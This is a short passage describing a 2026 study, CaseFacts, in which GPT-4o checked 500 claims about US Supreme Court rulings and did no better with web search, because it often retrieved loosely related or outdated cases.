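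Search can also fail to help because it finds the wrong sources. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o, a much older model, on 500 claims about US Supreme Court rulings. Its accuracy was 60.0% without search and 57.4% with unrestricted web search, a difference of 13 claims that could be due to chance. The researchers also found that the model often retrieved cases that were only loosely related. Checking such claims requires the one case that currently governs the question, but a web search returns many pages about older or similar cases.
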